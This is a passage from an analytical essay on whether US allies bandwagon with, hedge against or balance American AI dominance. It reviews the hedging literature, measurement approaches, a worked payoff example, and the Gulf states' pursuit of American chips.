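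In Kuik's terms, a light hedger would sign with two suppliers and keep its work portable. A heavy hedger would also pay for reserve models and domestic computing and accept some American irritation.

### How *The Hedgers* measures the capacity to hedge

The heavier measures require money, electricity and skilled people, which not every government has. Laïdi and Tiberghien make the most systematic recent attempt to identify the states with enough resources to hedge for years. They select eight from the Global South: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They assess them on eight metrics:

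1. trade exposure to the United States and China;
2. size of the economy;
3. financial assets, including central bank reserves and sovereign wealth funds;
4. military strength and the absence of a security guarantor;
5. strategic location;
6. role in global value chains and energy supply;
7. political ambition;
8. weight in international institutions such as the G20 and BRICS.

They combine these with the states' votes and actions over the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, interviews with officials, and their own observations of diplomatic meetings. One co-author advised the EU's foreign policy chief from 2020 to 2024. They cover AI through the third and sixth metrics, because they regard money and energy as the main requirements for future data centres.

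The design is better at describing strong hedgers than at showing what makes hedging work. Laïdi and Tiberghien chose states that had both the resources and a long record of hedging, and compared them only briefly with weaker cases such as Kuwait and Argentina. A proper test would include more states that tried to hedge and failed, as Georgia and Ukraine did. Some metrics also leave a lot to judgement. Qatar is on the list for its diplomacy and wealth, although it ranks fortieth in economic size and belongs to neither the G20 nor BRICS. The fourth metric counts against any state with a firm defence guarantee, so the results are of little use for understanding Europe or Japan.

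Laïdi and Tiberghien also stretch the financial comparison by arguing that hedgers are ambitious as well as defensive, and that uncertainty lets them "speculate" on several possible futures. In finance, speculators take on risk in hope of profit, while hedgers pay to reduce a risk they already have. A government that invests in American and Chinese AI companies because either might win is speculating, whereas one that gives up some expected gain so that neither country can cut it off is hedging.

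### What hedging predicts

If allies are hedging in AI, their precautions should be greatest where they could lose the most. They would build backups first for power grids, hospitals and defence, and keep buying American AI for routine office work. A government that starts by replacing American videoconferencing software, while its electricity network still depends on a single foreign cloud, is more likely to be protecting local companies than hedging.

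A hedging government should also increase its spending on both American AI and alternatives for at least a few years, because it wants the returns as well as the insurance. A steep fall in its American contracts would mean that it was leaving American AI, and a reserve that never received a budget would mean that it was only talking about hedging. A hedger would keep funding its reserve even if Washington offered better terms. If an ally promptly closed its reserve after Washington cut prices, the reserve was probably a bargaining tool.

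The theory's predictions about when allies will slow or stop their hedging are the easiest to prove wrong. Hedging is a response to uncertainty, so a binding American guarantee of access should slow the growth of reserves even if the American lead keeps widening. If allies with such a guarantee kept expanding their reserves at the same rate, they would be doing so for some reason other than insurance. Open hostility from Washington should also end the hedging, since a government facing a definite threat has to resist or give in.

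If hedging is insurance, how much a government hedges should depend as much on what it could lose as on how uncertain it is about the leader. The June order gave every foreign customer the same warning, but it threatened some governments much more than others. Those whose essential services already depended on American AI should therefore have a funded and rehearsed fallback by the end of 2027, well before governments that had barely begun to use it. If the heaviest users have done nothing by then and the lightest have spent the most, the insurance explanation is wrong.

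## How to tell the three strategies apart in AI policy

A government that orders 10,000 American AI chips may be siding with the United States for gain, building up the means to resist it, or insuring itself against the loss of American cloud services. The order looks the same in all three cases. Four questions about the act help to classify it:

1. Would the government have done it without America's rise in AI? If so, it is ordinary policy and supports none of the three readings.
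2. What does it cost? An act that costs no money, performance, freedom or American goodwill is weak evidence of any strategy.
3. Whom does it strengthen? Adding to America's power or revenue suggests bandwagoning, and reducing its ability to dictate terms suggests balancing. Hedging mainly helps the ally cope if its supply fails.
4. Can the government reverse it? Hedgers keep their choices open. A commitment that ties a state to the leader for many years suggests bandwagoning, and an equally lasting break with the leader suggests balancing.

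It is hard to know what a government would have done without an emerging AI hegemon. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that some countries build their own AI to protect local industry and jobs, and others to control sensitive data and avoid foreign technology. Dates can help separate these motives. France launched its first "sovereign cloud" project in 2009 (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025, *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*), so the French wish for domestic cloud services cannot be purely a reaction to American AI. A policy may also be a response to a third country. Ukraine moved its critical government registries to American clouds after Russia's 2022 invasion. The move deepened its dependence on American companies, but it was a defence against Moscow.

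Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends that middle powers control just enough of the AI stack, above all pooled computing, to be able to reverse their dependence. Any such fallback also weakens American leverage a little, so the difference between hedging and balancing is one of degree, and the size of the fallback is the best guide. Servers that can keep hospitals running are a hedge, while a joint programme that could supply other countries with rival models is closer to balancing because it would change what Washington can demand of those countries.

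A strategy is a pattern of acts, so the same act can belong to different strategies. A long contract with an American cloud provider looks like bandwagoning by itself, but it is part of a hedge if the ally also funds a reserve. The signs of each strategy also differ by layer of the AI stack.

| Layer | Bandwagoning | Hedging | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Reserves power for American-run data centres | Holds back some power for its own critical servers | Denies power to American operators to slow their growth |
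| Chips | Buys American chips and bars Chinese ones at Washington's request | Buys American chips but pays to test another make | Funds a rival chip industry with other states, or withholds parts from American firms |
| Data centres | Lets American companies own and run them | Runs a few critical sites with local staff | Builds a joint cluster to train a rival frontier model |
| Cloud services | Moves core records to one American provider for many years | Requires portable workloads and rehearses the switch | Shuts American providers out of the whole market |
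| Models | Makes American models the default and keeps no substitute | Keeps a tested open-weight model in reserve | Pays for a model meant to end American dominance |
| Applications | Adopts American standards and promotes them abroad | Keeps a local fallback for essential services | Organises other states to replace American products |

### Five hard examples

American companies now sell "sovereign" AI to governments that worry about depending on them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give buyers more control over local computing and data, but often change the form of buyers' dependence without ending it. Switching from Nvidia's version to AMD or Intel would be costly, according to CIO Dive.

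Whether a data centre full of American chips counts as hedging or bandwagoning depends mostly on who runs it. If the host country pays extra for a local operator, the centre is a hedge, though it enriches Nvidia and remains exposed to chip controls. If an American company runs the centre, the host gains investment but little independence, which fits bandwagoning better. Outsiders often cannot tell who the operator is. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to study 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total by value. The researchers could not identify the operator for another 53 percent of projects, which made up 36 percent of the value.

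A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips has committed itself to very little, though it seems to be siding with both powers, because it can replace the model fairly easily. It has paid the American company for hardware and may have paid the Chinese developer nothing, though wide use of the model adds to China's influence. As with other reserves, the model counts as a hedge only if the ministry pays for the protection, and not if it simply wanted something cheap.

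Balancing with open models would require several governments to cooperate. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, which would be viable only if a coalition of middle powers agreed on common standards for buying and using AI. A coalition that adopted such standards to escape American terms would be balancing, even if its members were downloading the same models as before.

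Governments sometimes regulate American companies for reasons other than resistance to the United States. German, Australian and Taiwanese agencies barred their staff from using Zoom, an American service, because some of its data passed through servers in mainland China. Other rules are a response to corporate power. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth attributes much recent state intervention in the AI economy to a few private firms' control over critical inputs. A government worried about that control would want to regulate those firms whatever their nationality.

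Ownership rules are better evidence of an ally's strategy than rules that treat every supplier alike. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the act aims to keep non-EU providers from running sensitive workloads. This fits hedging if European agencies accept higher prices or weaker services in return. Extending the strictest tier to the whole market would look more like balancing, but it could equally be meant to protect European cloud companies. Both motives would produce the same clauses, so the text of the law can't show which one is behind it.

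The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It reached that position through decades of commercial development, so the evidence of Dutch strategy is in the government's export controls, not in the monopoly itself. Since 2019, after American pressure, the government has not allowed ASML to sell these machines to China. The policy protects the American lead and costs ASML sales, and the government could reverse it by granting a licence. This supports reading the policy as bandwagoning, or as balancing against China if Dutch ministers saw Beijing as the greater danger. But fear of American retaliation would have led to the same decision, so the decision alone cannot show which motive mattered most. A threat to withhold machines from the factories that supply American AI companies would be much clearer evidence of balancing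 against Washington.

According to Radio Azattyk's *Pax Silica or WAICO*, Kazakhstan is the only country in both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation, and it is reportedly under pressure to choose. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country joined both because it needs technology from each superpower and wants a say in the rules.

Kazakhstan's double membership gives each power a little support and is easy to reverse, which suggests hedging. But signing required little of Kazakhstan, and its "multi-vector" foreign policy has meant courting Russia, China and the West at once since the 1990s. It would probably have joined any two rival groups that invited it. If Washington penalized it for staying in both, for example by denying it chips, and it stayed anyway, the evidence that it is hedging would be much stronger.

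### Chatham House's four pathways

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) instead sorts the options into four pathways to greater control over AI.

| Pathway | Example | Nearest strategy | Where they do not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize: become indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands (ASML), Taiwan (TSMC) | None | The leverage could serve any of the three |
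| Align: commit fully to one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Bandwagoning for profit | The advice includes keeping a way out |
| Share: pool resources and bargain together | European Union | Soft balancing or a joint hedge | Members may only want to save money |
| Hedge: mix foreign suppliers and build critical systems at home | Japan, Singapore | Hedging | The suppliers may all answer to Washington |

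The pathways match the three strategies only loosely because they describe ways of gaining control over AI, whereas the strategies describe a state's stance towards a leader. Chatham House says alignment "is not a hedge" because it is a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It then advises aligned states to maintain their own technical capacity and options for exit. A government that followed this advice would be a light hedger in Kuik's terms. The paper also recommends alignment to states facing acute security threats, and many of those states would be balancing against a third country in Walt's terms.

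Japan is an awkward example of hedging. Chatham House says that hedging suits countries with no immediate existential threat, but Japan's neighbours include nuclear-armed China and North Korea. Japan also relies on Nvidia and American cloud providers for computing and frontier models. Its own Japanese-language models for government services are the part of its policy that looks most like hedging.

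### Counting clouds and chips

The most detailed measurements concern who controls the computing hardware. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three levels: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips. They surveyed nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres, and that 132 of these, in 33 countries, had AI chips.

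A country's share of AI computing differs sharply depending on whether it is measured by location, owner or chip supplier. The United States hosts 26 AI regions and the European Union hosts 27. But American companies run 87 regions worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Nvidia supplies most of the chips. A data centre in Frankfurt could therefore be on German territory but have an American owner and American chips.

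The survey leaves out small local providers and governments' own machines, where an AI reserve would probably be. It also counts small and huge regions equally. Chinese companies run 30 percent of the AI regions, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 they owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years.

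Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins tried to explain why countries end up with American or Chinese clouds. They counted 526 "availability zones", each roughly one to three large data centres, that belonged to six American and Chinese companies in October 2023. Of these, 316 were in 37 countries and territories outside the United States and mainland China, and 219 of the 316 belonged to American companies. They then compared the American share of each host's zones with its trade, its security ties and its military disputes with the two powers since 1990.

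A one-standard-deviation shift in imports towards the United States was associated with 46 percent higher odds that a given cloud zone was American. The same shift in security ties was associated with 35 percent higher odds, and a shift towards conflict with the United States with 33 percent lower odds. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that commerce and host governments' choices explain the pattern better than pressure from Washington or Beijing. Countries in military disputes with a great power tended to have fewer of its data centres, whereas they should have had more if the great powers had been pushing their clouds into countries they wanted to coerce.

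The evidence for host governments' choices is weaker than the evidence for commerce, because a company may also avoid a country that is hostile to its home state, perhaps for fear of seizure or sanctions, without the host government having decided anything. The sample is small, and the correlations lose statistical significance once the model allows for other differences between countries. Thailand shows how a firm's decision can look like a state's. In 2023 Thailand, an American treaty ally, had only Chinese zones. Amazon opened data centres there in January 2025, which would have moved Thailand's score towards the United States whether or not its foreign policy had changed.

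### Scoring relations between states

Event data come closer to what governments do. In *Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition*, Hu, Yuan and Liu (2025) used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world and scores each from −10 (extreme conflict) to +10 (extreme cooperation). The researchers multiplied each score by the logarithm of the number of times the news mentioned the event, so that widely reported events counted for more. They then compared 19 countries' relations with China and the United States from 2000 to 2023 on a scale from 0 (closest to the United States) to 100 (closest to China).

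Cambodia averaged more than 80 and Malaysia about 70, while Japan scored about 38 and India 37, with lower scores meaning closer alignment with the United States. India's score is odd because it has no American defence treaty, yet it appears closer to the United States than Japan does. This is probably because a quarrel with China moves a country towards the American end of the scale even if nothing changes between that country and Washington. Scores near 50 are also ambiguous, since a state could get one by courting both powers or by having little to do with either. The method assumes that these countries are hedging and measures the results, so it cannot test whether they hedge. It also does not separate AI policy from other issues, such as fishing disputes.

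Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, measures alignment by what two countries' armed forces do together. The model has seven steps in three stages:

- **Early:** confidence-building measures, then regular military consultations.
- **Moderate:** cooperation on military technology with exchanges of personnel, then regular joint exercises.
- **Advanced:** an integrated command, then joint deployments or shared bases, then a common defence policy.

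Two countries' score is the highest step they reach. Korolev gives treaties little weight because the United States works far more closely with Taiwan, which has no treaty, than with Thailand, which has one. He leaves out economic and diplomatic ties because no theory shows how much trade is equivalent to a joint military exercise. As a result, a country could share a military command with the United States, ban American cloud services from every ministry, and still score as closely aligned.

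One of Korolev's rules is still useful for AI. If an ally cooperates with its partner's rival at a comparable level, its behaviour is closer to hedging than to alignment. A government that let both Chinese and American companies run its critical systems would therefore not be closely aligned with either country. Using a Chinese model for routine translation would hardly affect its alignment.

Indices of AI sovereignty measure capacity rather than alignment. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) combines a country's strength in data, computing, models and norms, weighted by the country's own priorities. A state could therefore raise its score by buying American chips while moving closer to Washington.

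To separate governments' choices from companies', researchers would need procurement contracts, licence conditions, reserve budgets and records of offers governments turned down. Rejected offers would be especially informative because they show what a government was willing to give up, but governments seldom publish them.

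## Which conditions favour each strategy

An ally's circumstances can affect its choice of strategy by changing how likely the leader is to exploit the ally's dependence, or by changing what the ally would gain or lose from joining, hedging or resisting. Some circumstances do both, and the two effects can favour different strategies.

### How strong the leader is

Waltz expected states to resist a power that keeps growing, while Wohlforth expected them to stop resisting once its lead is large enough. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Davide Fiammenghi, 2011) combines the two ideas in a curve that relates a state's share of power to its security, defined as its probability of survival.

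At first a state becomes safer as its power grows. It can deter its rivals, and its allies welcome the added strength. Past a certain point, which Fiammenghi calls the security threshold, further growth makes the state less safe. Its coalition can already deter an attack, so extra strength does little for the allies but gives the state more control over them. Eventually some allies fear that control more than they fear the enemy, and leave. Past a second, "absolute" threshold, no possible coalition could defeat the state, so its opponents give in and it becomes safer again.

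Fiammenghi puts the first threshold at about a third of the military resources in the system, a preliminary figure he takes from Levy and Thompson's work on Europe's land powers. The second would be 50 percent if running an alliance took no resources, but he lowers it to about 45 percent because it always takes some. In his view, the United States passed the second threshold when the Soviet Union collapsed. He rejects Levy and Thompson's other finding, that states seldom combine against sea powers, because Levy and Thompson count Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers although neither came close to hegemony. If he is right, an AI exporter has less reason to expect that resembling a sea power will keep other states from combining against it.

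The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, which puts it far beyond both of Fiammenghi's thresholds on that one measure. But his figures refer to military capability, and the American share depends on machines and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. He also warns against simply counting the states on each side. Many small states joined Napoleon, but Austria, Britain and Russia repeatedly endangered France. Likewise, one ally that makes lithography machines could matter more to American AI than a dozen that only sign a declaration.

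On Fiammenghi's curve, states side with a leader at one end because its strength protects them, and at the other because they have no choice. The curve has no separate stage for hedging, which would make most sense near the second threshold, where a government can't tell whether it can still resist.

### The frontier premium and the speed of progress

A customer cares less about the leader's total power than about how much worse the next-best system is. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They combine it with the speed of progress to get four scenarios. Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large premium. The other three are arranged below as their names suggest.

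| | Large premium | Small premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, large amounts of compute produce dramatic gains that rivals cannot copy. Developers learn to prevent distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and American export controls preserve the country's lead in chips. The US government then has the ability and an incentive to restrict the best systems, and allies lobby for a place in a tiered system of access.

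When the premium is small, allies lose little by hedging at either speed of progress, because the backup model is nearly as good as the original. When the premium is large and progress is slow, hedging is harder, but allies have time to negotiate access or build their own models. Hedging is hardest in Chokepoint World, where the premium is large and progress is fast, so a reserve model falls further behind every month. Winter-Levy et al. caution that the two variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute may produce both rapid progress and a large premium, and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

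The premium also affects the leader's incentives. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), another essay by Leicht, points out that guarding a model achieves little if competitors soon release something similar. A wide premium therefore makes restrictions more likely, which gives the ally more reason to want insurance. But it also makes the alternatives worse, so the insurance covers less.

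### The alternatives an ally can use

Governments differ in which substitutes they can accept, even if the premium is the same for everyone. ORF Middle East, the Gulf branch of an Indian think tank, judges Chinese open-weight models sufficient for most business work, but an ally whose security services rule them out faces a wider gap than a neighbour willing to use them. Which substitutes are acceptable also varies within a government because, as Stanford FSI notes, some uses need frontier systems, while "good enough" ones suffice for others.

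Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a coalition that pools money and talent to build a shared open model, one or two steps behind the frontier. The coalition would only need to keep enough competition going that no developer could dictate terms. Leicht's objection to fast followers applies if Washington cuts off access altogether, but the shared model could still keep prices down while access continues.

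Alternative chips are scarcer than alternative models. In July 2025 AI Frontiers estimated that Huawei's Ascend and Amazon's Trainium chips together equalled nearly a tenth of the previous year's growth in AI chips. Huawei is the only one of the two companies outside Washington's control.

### How much hedging the leader tolerates

A leader can make hedging difficult even where good alternatives exist, for example by forcing allies to choose between rival groups, as the State Department's draft letter would have done. AI Frontiers links a leader's tolerance of hedging to what it thinks AI is for. A leader that sees AI mainly as a weapon will share its best systems only with partners that are hard to replace and can protect them from theft, while one that sees AI mainly as an export will tolerate customers who also consider other suppliers. In the essay's most difficult case, the United States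 restricts access to its models while China sells good ones cheaply, and an ally that chooses the Chinese models may later find that it needed the American ones.

The fullest account of how hedging goes wrong comes from Korolev, in *When Hedging Fails* (2025). He counts hedging as successful if a state keeps both its territory and its freedom to make its own decisions. His explanation has three parts:

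- **Structural uncertainty** is high when nobody knows how strong the great powers are or how hard they will compete. As their rivalry sharpens, uncertainty falls and they press smaller states to take sides.
- **Protective options** are partners or institutions with a firm commitment to help in a crisis.
- **Geopolitical prudence** is leaders' ability to judge the first two accurately and to limit risks instead of chasing gains.

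How carefully a government hedges and whether it has a protector matter more when uncertainty is low. A careless government with no protector may get away with hedging while uncertainty is high, but the same carelessness can be disastrous once uncertainty falls.

Georgia is his most detailed case. President Mikheil Saakashvili made his first official state visit to Moscow, and in May 2004 Russian diplomats helped him remove the defiant leader of the Adjara region. He also sent more than 2,000 soldiers to the American-led war in Iraq. But in April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia would one day join, and Moscow began arming separatists in Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, privately warned Saakashvili that America would not go to war with Russia for Georgia, but a month before the war she publicly promised to do everything possible to help resolve the conflicts.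 Georgian leaders believed the public encouragement. On 7 August Georgia attacked the South Ossetian capital, Russia responded with a large-scale invasion, and no American troops came.

Korolev's other example of failed hedging is Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych, who overestimated his ability to manoeuvre between Russia and the West. Malaysia and Vietnam succeeded by keeping their aims modest and cultivating regional institutions and outside powers. The Philippines partly succeeded. President Rodrigo Duterte hedged while he doubted that America would defend his country. After Washington reaffirmed its commitment, the Philippines turned to balancing against China, which gave it more security but less independence.

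Five cases are too few to establish the model, and Korolev presents them only as a test of its plausibility. Both failures involved neighbours of Russia, which was willing to invade, so geography could explain much of the contrast with Southeast Asia. It is also much easier to tell whether a policy was prudent after a disaster than before one.

Still, an ally could easily repeat Georgia's mistake with AI by treating friendly relations as a guarantee. The foreign organisations that joined Anthropic's programme in early June had the developer's goodwill, but it didn't help them when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. A prudent ally would get a commitment from whoever can stop the service.

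### What the ally can bargain with

The leader may tolerate more from an ally that has things it wants. Chatham House lists chipmaking, affordable energy and influence over regulation among the strengths that raise a middle power's standing. It advises these countries to pick one or two specialities, block foreign takeovers of the companies that hold them, and trade those capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing.

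Forethought suggests that, besides hosting data centres, an ally could give AI companies more to lose from a cut-off by using so much AI that they would not want to lose its business, and by buying shares in them once they go public. Both would give the companies a reason to lobby for the ally. The June order shows that this may do little to prevent a cut-off, because Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers and had to cut them off anyway.

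Different assets favour different strategies. Land and electricity are most valuable to an ally that wants to bandwagon, since American companies will pay for them. A monopoly on some part of the supply chain is better suited to hedging, because it makes the leader hesitate to punish the ally for keeping a backup. An ally that wants to balance needs chips, researchers and money that it can use without the leader's help.

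The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the idea that Europe can gain power by tying its industry to American developers. She thinks the permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks that others want to offer American companies would only deepen those companies' hold on Europe. Her criticism is strongest where the ally gives up something it cannot take back, such as industrial data, for access that Washington can withdraw. It applies less to an ally that keeps control of an asset it can withhold later.

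### Domestic politics and leaders' judgement

Ministers also need domestic support for whichever strategy they choose. Hedging is hard to sell to voters because, like insurance, it costs money now and may never be needed, while a new data centre brings investment that ministers can publicise straight away. Local technology companies are more likely to support hedging, since they profit from any policy that favours domestic suppliers.

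Korolev's *Between Scylla and Charybdis* examines why Australia, an American treaty ally, stopped hedging between the United States and China. China was taking about 32 percent of Australia's exports by 2012–13, and between 2014 and 2019 Australia hosted six exercises that brought American and Chinese soldiers together. But in 2021 it joined AUKUS, a pact with Britain and the United States to obtain nuclear-powered submarines. Korolev argues that the sharpening US-China rivalry caused the change, and that anti-Chinese feeling at home affected only how far it went. Australia sided with the United States because of their existing alliance, since a country with a protector has less reason to give in to the power it fears.

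He and Feng give leaders' perceptions a much larger role. In their "preference-for-change" model, leaders ask what their country would gain and lose if China's rise transformed the international order.

| | Low expected costs | High expected costs |
|---|---|---|
| **High expected benefits** | Bandwagon with the rising power | Hedge |
| **Low expected benefits** | Pass the buck | Balance against the rising power |

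Singapore's leaders expected large gains from China's growth but feared the decline of American power, so they hedged. They agreed in 2012 to let the US Navy deploy four warships there, and endorsed China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme a year later. Australia's leaders saw mainly disadvantages in these changes. The phrase "rules-based order" appeared 11 times in Australia's 2013 defence white paper and 56 times in the 2016 edition, which He and Feng treat as a sign of anxiety about losing an order that had served the country well.

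New Zealand does not fit Korolev's view well. It is a liberal democracy in the same region as Australia and also shares intelligence with the United States, yet it has sided against China much less firmly than Australia has. The comparison is imperfect because the United States suspended its alliance with New Zealand in the 1980s, but the difference suggests that great-power rivalry leaves governments some choice. The weakness in He and Feng's account is that they infer leaders' beliefs largely from official statements, which governments also write to justify decisions they have already made.

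Applying the model to AI requires taking the growth of American dominance as the change that leaders are judging. Leaders who expect cheap, reliable services should join, those who expect coercion and little else should resist, and those who expect a lot of both should hedge. A government that expects AI to make little difference would stay out. This last group may shrink quickly as the technology improves.

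### A settlement between Washington and Beijing

All this assumes that the United States and China keep competing for partners, but they might instead agree on terms without consulting other countries. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) calls the summit "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference where the wartime Allies decided much of Poland's future with no Poles present. The columnist, Gideon Rachman, found the meeting chilling even though the three leaders agreed on nothing significant.

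A real settlement between the United States and China could help or hurt allies. Korolev notes that small states find it easier to hedge between great powers that get along, because neither demands loyalty. But a great power with no rival to worry about has less reason to court anyone. The worst settlement for allies would restrict powerful models everywhere, because they would lose Chinese open models, the best substitute for American AI. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that harmful misuse could force China to release fewer open models even without a deal, which would have a similar effect.

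A government can prepare for a settlement between the United States and China by working out which of its backups depend on their rivalry. Model weights and chips already in its own data centres would still be usable after a settlement, although they would age. Threatening Washington with a switch to Chinese suppliers would no longer work.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these conditions interact. The leader exploits its allies' dependence with probability q and stays benign with probability 1 − q. An ally that bandwagons gets the best technology if the leader stays benign, but suffers most if it does not. Hedging means giving up some of the gains from a benign leader to limit the damage from an exploitative one. An ally that balances gives up most of the gains and is almost immune to exploitation.

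| Strategy | Payoff if the leader stays benign | Payoff if it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 10 | −10 |
| Hedge | 7 | −2 |
| Balance | 2 | 1 |

The expected payoff of each strategy is its two payoffs weighted by their chances:

- Bandwagon: 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q
- Hedge: 7(1 − q) − 2q = 7 − 9q
- Balance: 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q

Bandwagoning and hedging are equally good when 10 − 20q = 7 − 9q, which gives 11q = 3, or q ≈ 0.27. Hedging and balancing are equally good when 7 − 9q = 2 − q, which gives 8q = 5, or q = 0.625. The ally should therefore bandwagon when q is below 0.27, hedge when it is between 0.27 and 0.625, and balance when it is above 0.625.

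If the frontier premium widens, backups and home-grown systems are worth much less. Suppose hedging now pays 4 or −6 and balancing pays −1 or −4, so their expected payoffs are 4 − 10q and −1 − 3q. Bandwagoning is then the best choice until q = 0.60, where 10 − 20q = 4 − 10q, and balancing is best above q ≈ 0.71, where 4 − 10q = −1 − 3q. Hedging is best only in the narrow range between them. An ally could therefore think exploitation more likely than not and still do best by bandwagoning, because its alternatives are so poor.

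The final case keeps the first payoffs, except that an otherwise benign leader punishes hedging and balancing by 3 each. Hedging then yields 4 or −2, an average of 4 − 6q, and balancing yields −1 or 1, an average of −1 + 2q. The lower boundary rises to 6/14, or about 0.43. The upper boundary stays at 0.625 because the punishment hurts hedgers and balancers equally.

| Conditions | Bandwagon | Hedge | Balance |
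|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | q below 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.625 | above 0.625 |
| Wider frontier premium | below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.71 | above 0.71 |
| Leader punishes both alternatives | below 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.625 | above 0.625 |

If the leader instead imposed a penalty of 3 on balancers alone, hedging would be the best strategy from 0.27 to 0.73. Washington could therefore discourage outright resistance most effectively by not punishing hedgers.

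### Where the example is too simple

The ally's own choice may change q, which the example treats as a fixed fact about the leader. Hedging could lower q because a supplier gains less by squeezing a customer who can leave. Suppose q is 0.25 for an ally that bandwagons and 0.15 for one that hedges. With the original payoffs, bandwagoning then yields 5 and hedging 5.65. If q were 0.25 for both, hedging would yield only 4.75. But hedging could instead raise q if the leader treats loyal followers better and saves its pressure for those it distrusts.

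A wider premium may also raise q, as the AI Frontiers argument implies. With the original payoffs and q at 0.30, an ally does best by hedging, which yields 4.3. If the premium widens and q rises to 0.65, hedging is still best but yields −2.5. An observer would see the ally hedging in both cases and might miss how much worse its position had become.

An ally's early choices can limit its later ones. Suppose there are two rounds, q is 0.25, and everyone learns after the first round whether the leader is benign. An ally that hedged can then bandwagon for 10 if the leader is benign or balance for 1 if it is not, which is worth 7.75 on average. With 4.75 from the first round, its expected total is 12.5. An ally that bandwagoned and is now too entangled to leave expects 5 in each round, or 10 in total. Bandwagoning was slightly better in a single round, so the advantage of hedging here comes entirely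 from being able to change course.

Lock-in can also favour joining early. If the leader reserves its best terms for the first partners, an ally that hedges while it gathers information may be too late to get them. Winter-Levy and his co-authors make a related point about building strengths at home, arguing that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had waited for certainty before investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

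### Waiting for others to balance

The example's least realistic assumption is that each ally chooses alone. Balancing usually works only if several allies do it together. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) observes that middle powers who want to reshape the global order still have to work out how to cooperate.

Suppose ten allies could each contribute to a shared open model. A contribution costs the contributor 3 and is worth 1 to every ally, including itself. If all ten pay, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. But if one doesn't pay and the other nine do, it gains 9. An ally that pays alone gets 1 − 3 = −2. Whatever the others do, each ally is better off by 2 if it doesn't pay, so nobody pays and all ten get nothing. This is free-riding, and Silicon Continent's proposal is vulnerable to it because anyone can download an open model.

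The coalition could restrict the model to members, as a closed frontier project might. That would stop free-riding, but governments would still need to trust each other to join. If the project needs six members to succeed, a government that expects only three others to join would waste its money by joining. Ten governments could therefore all want the project and still wait, because each correctly sees that too few others have committed. Unlike He and Feng's buck-passers, who stay out because they have little at stake, these governments may have a great deal at stake.

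The threat of punishment makes waiting even more attractive. The first ally to sign faces the leader's retaliation alone, while the leader can hardly punish the tenth without punishing everyone. A partial remedy, common in treaties, is a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed. This protects early signatories from paying for a project that never starts, but not from retaliation for signing.

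## The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have competed for American chips, data centres and shares in American AI companies, and no Gulf monarchy has tried to organise resistance to America's lead in AI. The three countries can offer money, land and cheap energy, have no large software industry to protect, and have a grievance over the diffusion rule, so they fit Schweller's profile of early joiners. But they also lie within range of Iranian missiles and have relied on American forces for decades, so Walt's theory might explain their choices just as well.

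### How G42 got its chips

Emirati AI policy runs largely through G42, an Abu Dhabi company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother. In late 2023 the Biden administration in effect barred shipments of Nvidia's best chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia because both had close ties to Chinese technology companies. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* reports that Gulf officials preferred American technology, but that Chinese suppliers quickly stepped in with AI platforms with few limits on their use.

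Washington was particularly worried about G42. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), the Financial Times revealed a 2022 American intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China then used it to improve two of its missiles. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory".

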